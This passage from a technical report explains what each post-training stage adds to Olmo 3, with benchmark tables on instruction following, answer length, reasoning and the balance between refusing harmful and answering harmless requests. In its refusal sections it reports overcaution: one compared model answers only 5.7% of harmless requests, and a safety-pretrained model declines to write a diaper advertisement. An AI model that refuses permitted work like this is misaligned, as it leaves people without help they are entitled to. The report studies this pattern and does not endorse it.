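where x is the request, y_c the better answer, y_r the worse one, and |y| an answer's length in tokens. π_ref is the model before this stage, π_θ is the model in training, β is 5, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. At the start the two models are identical, so the difference is 0 and σ gives 0.5. Suppose that training then raises the log-probability of a 100-token better answer by 10 and lowers that of a 200-token worse answer by 20. The two terms are 0.5 and −0.5, their difference is 1, and σ gives 0.73. Dividing by length keeps a long answer from dominating just because it has more tokens.

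In preference tuning, the contrast between the better and worse answer in each pair matters more than the better answer itself. When Ai2 fine-tuned an early version of Think 7B on only the better answers, its average score on ten tests fell from 70.3 to 64.5. Preference tuning on the pairs instead raised the score to 72.9.

### Why Olmo 3's base model has instructions but no chat markers

Ai2 deliberately included instruction and reasoning data in midtraining, so the base model is trained on many requests with answers before post-training begins. In a trial with an earlier data mixture, this data raised the base model's average score from 48.8 to 50.7 and its mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7.

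It has not seen them in a chat template. In short trial runs, Ettinger and colleagues trained base models on Tülu 3's fine-tuning data in three formats and tested them on school mathematics problems:

| Format of the training data | Score |
|---|---|
| No chat markers | 49.43 |
| Chat template written in ordinary text | 46.02 |
| Chat template with reserved tokens | 0 |

The models in the last row could still do mathematics, but they kept writing the reserved tokens in their output, which mostly prevented the scoring program from finding the answers. Ai2 removed the template from midtraining and separated requests from answers with line breaks.

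This is good evidence of where the template comes from. Ordinary next-token training can teach a model to write the markers, and any stage that includes them could do so. Olmo 3 learns them during supervised fine-tuning because Ai2 kept them out of all earlier stages. Zhan and colleagues compared only base models with tuned ones, so their result on reserved markers doesn't show which stage was responsible.

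### What supervised fine-tuning adds

The fine-tuning data for Instruct include about 110,000 safety examples, or 5% of the total, and 137,000 requests with precise conditions on the answer. To see what each kind of data contributes, Ai2 fine-tuned an OLMo 2 model on 100,000 reasoning examples, then repeated the training with one extra dataset at a time. The main measure of instruction following was IFEval, which uses a program to check conditions such as length or required words. The model scored 35.7 with reasoning examples alone, 40.9 with safety examples added, and 70.4 with precise instructions added. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on that kind of request rather than from training on more answers in general.

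Ai2 also had to teach the assistant its identity at this stage. Much of the example text came from other developers' models, such as DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4.1, and a model trained on their answers can learn to identify itself by their names. Ai2 filtered out mentions of those names and trained Think on 290 examples about being Olmo.

Ai2 started Instruct's supervised fine-tuning from the fine-tuned Think model, which had learned to reason at length before every answer. After this second round, on 3.4 billion tokens compared with Think's 45.4 billion, Instruct gave short answers without a reasoning block. At 7 billion parameters, the average safety score rose from 65.8 to 89.5. The same method thus produced two quite different assistants because the training examples differed. Think may have been weaker on safety because its training answers to safety requests came from DeepSeek R1.

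### Scores after each stage

Ai2's results for the 32-billion-parameter models show the changes that followed. IFBench is a harder test of following precise instructions. AlpacaEval uses a judge model to compare answers to everyday requests and corrects for answer length. The safety score is an average of several tests. Higher is better on all four measures.

| Model, after its latest stage | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval | Safety |
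|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, supervised fine-tuning | 87.7 | 29.7 | 42.2 | 92.1 |
| Instruct, preference tuning | 87.3 | 36.3 | 69.7 | 88.9 |
| Instruct, reinforcement learning | 88.8 | 39.7 | 59.8 | 89.5 |
| Think, supervised fine-tuning | 83.9 | 37.0 | 69.1 | 64.8 |
| Think, preference tuning | 80.6 | 34.4 | 78.6 | 65.3 |
| Think, reinforcement learning (750 steps) | 89.0 | 47.6 | 74.2 | 68.8 |
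| Think, reinforcement learning (2,300 steps) | 93.8 | 68.1 | 69.1 | 83.6 |

The table has no row for the base model because Ai2 scored the base models on other tests. It therefore shows how much the later stages added, but not how much supervised fine-tuning added.

Instruct had little left to gain on IFEval, and the changes there are close to noise, since scores typically vary by about 0.9 between runs of the same model. Preference tuning raised its AlpacaEval score by 27.5 points, which fits the expectation that this stage mainly changes style. Ettinger and colleagues admit that they don't love the style that does well on such tests, with its bold type and lists. But preference tuning affected more than style. It also raised Instruct's score on one set of competition mathematics problems from 8.2 to 23.3, and reinforcement learning raised it to 57.9.

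Think fits the expectation less well. Reinforcement learning nearly doubled its IFBench score, from 34.4 to 68.1. A program gave the model a reward of 1 if an answer met every condition in the request and 0 otherwise. Some of the conditions came from IFEval, so a gain on that test was likely. IFBench is better evidence because Ai2 kept its test conditions out of training.

An experiment with Think 7B tested preference tuning and reinforcement learning separately and together. After supervised fine-tuning, the model scored 77.9 on IFEval, which measures how well a model follows precise instructions. Preference tuning alone lowered the score to 75.9, reinforcement learning alone raised it to 82.8, and both together raised it to 82.3. The gain therefore came from reinforcement learning and didn't depend on preference tuning. These are single runs, but the difference is well above the usual variation.

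### The line between refusing and helping

In Du and colleagues' comparison, the clearest measurement of how supervised fine-tuning affects refusal, Llama-3.1-8B refused 21% of harmful requests before Tülu 3's fine-tuning and 99% after it. In Olmo 3, the interesting changes come after supervised fine-tuning and aren't visible in an average safety score. One of the tests in that average, WildJailbreak, contains 2,000 harmful requests disguised, for instance, as fiction, and 250 harmless requests that look like such attacks.

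| 32B model, after its latest stage | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct, supervised fine-tuning | 83.5% | 86.9% |
| Instruct, preference tuning | 51.5% | 99.6% |
| Instruct, reinforcement learning | 60.5% | 98.8% |
| Think, supervised fine-tuning | 17.6% | 99.2% |
| Think, preference tuning | 17.5% | 99.6% |
| Think, reinforcement learning (750 steps) | 25.6% | 99.7% |
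| Think, reinforcement learning (2,300 steps) | 71.7% | 92.3% |

After supervised fine-tuning, Instruct refused about one in eight of the harmless requests. Preference tuning almost eliminated these refusals, but the model now complied with about half of the disguised harmful requests. However, on HarmBench, whose harmful requests are mostly explicit, the share of safe responses rose from 90.5% to 93.9%. Preference tuning seems to have made the model more willing to comply mainly when a request's purpose is unclear.

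Reinforcement learning did not shift refusals consistently in one direction. It made Instruct 32B and Think 32B refuse more of the disguised requests, but lowered Instruct 7B's refusal rate from 72.5% to 69.1%. The large change in Think 32B between 750 and 2,300 steps is hard to explain, because the training requests covered precise instructions, mathematics, code and general chat, with no category for safety. A judge model scored the chat answers and may have given higher scores to refusals of some requests, but this is a guess.

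The two columns have to be read together. K2-V2, a 70-billion-parameter model from another developer that Ai2 tested for comparison, refused 99.6% of the harmful requests but answered only 5.7% of the harmless ones. Its average safety score of 88.5 was still higher than that of any version of Think.

The expectation that supervised fine-tuning supplies most refusals holds for Instruct, whose safety average was highest after that stage, at 92.1. But for Think, longer reinforcement learning raised the safety average by nearly 15 points.

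### Length and the end of a reasoning block

Preference tuning tends to make answers longer, because judges favour long answers and large models write more than small ones. In a fifth of Ai2's pairs, the better answer was over 500 tokens longer than the worse one. A model trained on such pairs learns to write longer answers as well as better ones. For Instruct, Ai2 therefore kept only chat pairs whose answers differed in length by at most 100 tokens. This substantially shortened the model's answers and lowered its mathematics scores somewhat, but the shorter version almost always did better in the team's informal tests.

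Reinforcement learning can make responses longer or shorter. Olmo 3 uses group relative policy optimisation with eight responses to a request, but it calculates each response's credit as its score minus the group's average, without dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose five responses are correct and score 1, while two wrong responses and one that reaches the length limit before giving an answer score 0. The average is 0.625, so each correct response gets a credit of +0.375 and each of the others gets −0.625. Training makes the tokens of the five correct responses more probable and those of the other three less probable.

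The penalty on each token also depends on how the program averages over tokens. Suppose two wrong answers each have a credit of −0.625, but one is 1,000 tokens long and the other is 10,000. If the program averages within each answer first, each token in the longer answer receives a tenth of the penalty, so training penalises wrong answers less per token when they are longer. Olmo 3's training program instead divides by the total number of tokens in all the answers, which gives each token the same weight.

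Reinforcement learning should also favour attempts that close the reasoning block and answer in time, even without a reward for the closing marker itself. A model that is still reasoning at the limit of 32,768 tokens hasn't given an answer, so it will normally score 0.

Some evidence for this comes from Olmo 3 RL-Zero, a set of models that Ai2 trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. At first, Ai2 left answers that hit the 12,000-token limit out of the loss. Without those failures to learn from, the models wrote longer answers on average. Ai2 later included those answers in the loss and raised the limit to 16,000 tokens, and the final mathematics results improved.

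Answer length also depends on what the model could do before reinforcement learning. Ai2 applied the same reinforcement learning to two early base models. One model's answers grew longer. The other had seen too little reasoning in midtraining, and its answers neither grew longer nor started to include checking and backtracking. Think 7B already wrote very long answers after supervised fine-tuning, and their length dipped slightly during reinforcement learning before rising slowly.

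Models probably learn to close the reasoning block during supervised fine-tuning. Ai2 removed every example that had an opening reasoning marker but no closing one, and generated new answers where the originals broke off. But Ai2's stage-by-stage tables don't show how often a model closed its reasoning block, ended its turn, or wrote the user's next message, or whether it kept to the assistant's role. The closest measurement of stopping is still Bai and colleagues' fine-tuning on school essays with and without end tokens.

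### Chat and refusals in pretraining

This section has assigned behaviours to stages as if the base model started without them, which is becoming less true. Qwen2's developers put instruction data into pretraining, much as Ai2 did in midtraining. Qwen3-8B-Base also comes with its tuned version's chat template, although that doesn't prove the model was trained on text in that format.

*Safety Pretraining* moved refusal itself into the first stage. Its developers trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on web text that classifiers had scored from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful). They treated the text according to its score:

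- For scores of 1 to 3, a language model rewrote the page with context and warnings, for example as a conversation in which a parent explains a photograph of a lynching to a child.
- For scores of 4 and 5, it turned the page into a dialogue where a user asks for something harmful and an assistant declines. The assistant doesn't judge the user, gives a reason, and offers an alternative where there is one.
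- Some of these dialogues then became articles about why such requests are wrong.

In the dialogues, the developers often replaced "User" and "Assistant" with personal names or occupations such as "student" and "teacher", so that refusal wouldn't be tied to one pair of labels. They also inserted a warning token throughout unsafe passages. When the finished model generates text, the program running it can check one token ahead and discard the continuations most likely to produce that warning.

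To test base models, the developers reworded harmful requests as texts to complete. The ordinary base model produced harmful completions 44% of the time and the safety-pretrained one 11%. This controlled comparison shows that pretraining data can make a base model much safer before any tuning. A base model can also avoid a harmful completion by changing the subject, so these rates don't quite measure refusal.

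Both models then went through instruction tuning that included safety examples, after which harmful answers were close to zero for both. The difference returned when the developers fine-tuned the models again on harmless school mathematics:

| Pretraining data | Harmful answers after the mathematics fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Safe text and rewritten unsafe text | 33.6% |
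| The same, with refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, with articles on ethics | 20.0% |
| The same, with warning tokens | about 8% |

Removing all unsafe text made the results slightly worse, possibly because the model had no examples of how to handle such text. The refusal dialogues account for 8.5 points, but the developers added the ingredients cumulatively, so a different order might have given different shares. When they used the warning token only during instruction tuning, the rate was about 30%. Supervised fine-tuning was enough to produce refusals in all these models, and pretraining determined how well the refusals survived further training.

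*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) adds two reasons for caution. Its ordinary base model gave harmful completions only 9.89% of the time on the same prompts, so the 44% is not typical of base models. Adding regular safety reflections to pretraining lowered the rate to 2.92% in one version and 1.01% in another. The paper also found that the safety-pretrained model refused harmless requests. For example, it declined to write a diaper advertisement, saying it couldn't help with children's products. *Safety Pretraining* had found no overall increase in such refusals on 300 harmless requests about sensitive subjects.

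The cleanest test of the stages would start from a base model trained on no chatbot text and measure every behaviour after each stage. Luo and colleagues' model, trained on text up to 1913, comes closest. It learned to answer after training on a thousand examples, but that result is little evidence about refusal and no evidence about preference tuning or reinforcement learning.

The table combines this evidence with results from earlier sections. "Measured" means an experiment isolated the effect in at least one model, and "inferred" means the effect follows from the training data or the objective.

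| Behaviour | Pretraining and midtraining | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the chat template and taking turns | Can continue a labelled dialogue (measured) | Teaches the markers (inferred for Olmo 3) | Practises later turns (inferred) | Little change (inferred) |
| Keeping to the assistant's role | Can represent a helpful professional (measured) | Makes the assistant the default (inferred) | Adjusts its manner (inferred) | Little change (inferred) |
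| Stopping after an answer | Rarely stops after one (measured) | Teaches the end token (measured) | Changes how long answers run (measured) | Discourages answers that hit the limit (measured) |
| Closing a reasoning block | Provides reasoning to build on (measured) | Teaches the closing marker (inferred) | Little change (inferred) | Favours finishing in time (inferred) |
| Refusing harmful requests | Some refusals, more if the data include them (measured) | Supplies most refusals (measured) | Shifts towards helping in Instruct (measured) | Shifts either way (measured) |
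| Following precise instructions | Not measured by stage; some ability likely (inferred) | Large gain from matching examples (measured) | Small or mixed effect (measured) | Large gain in Think (measured) |
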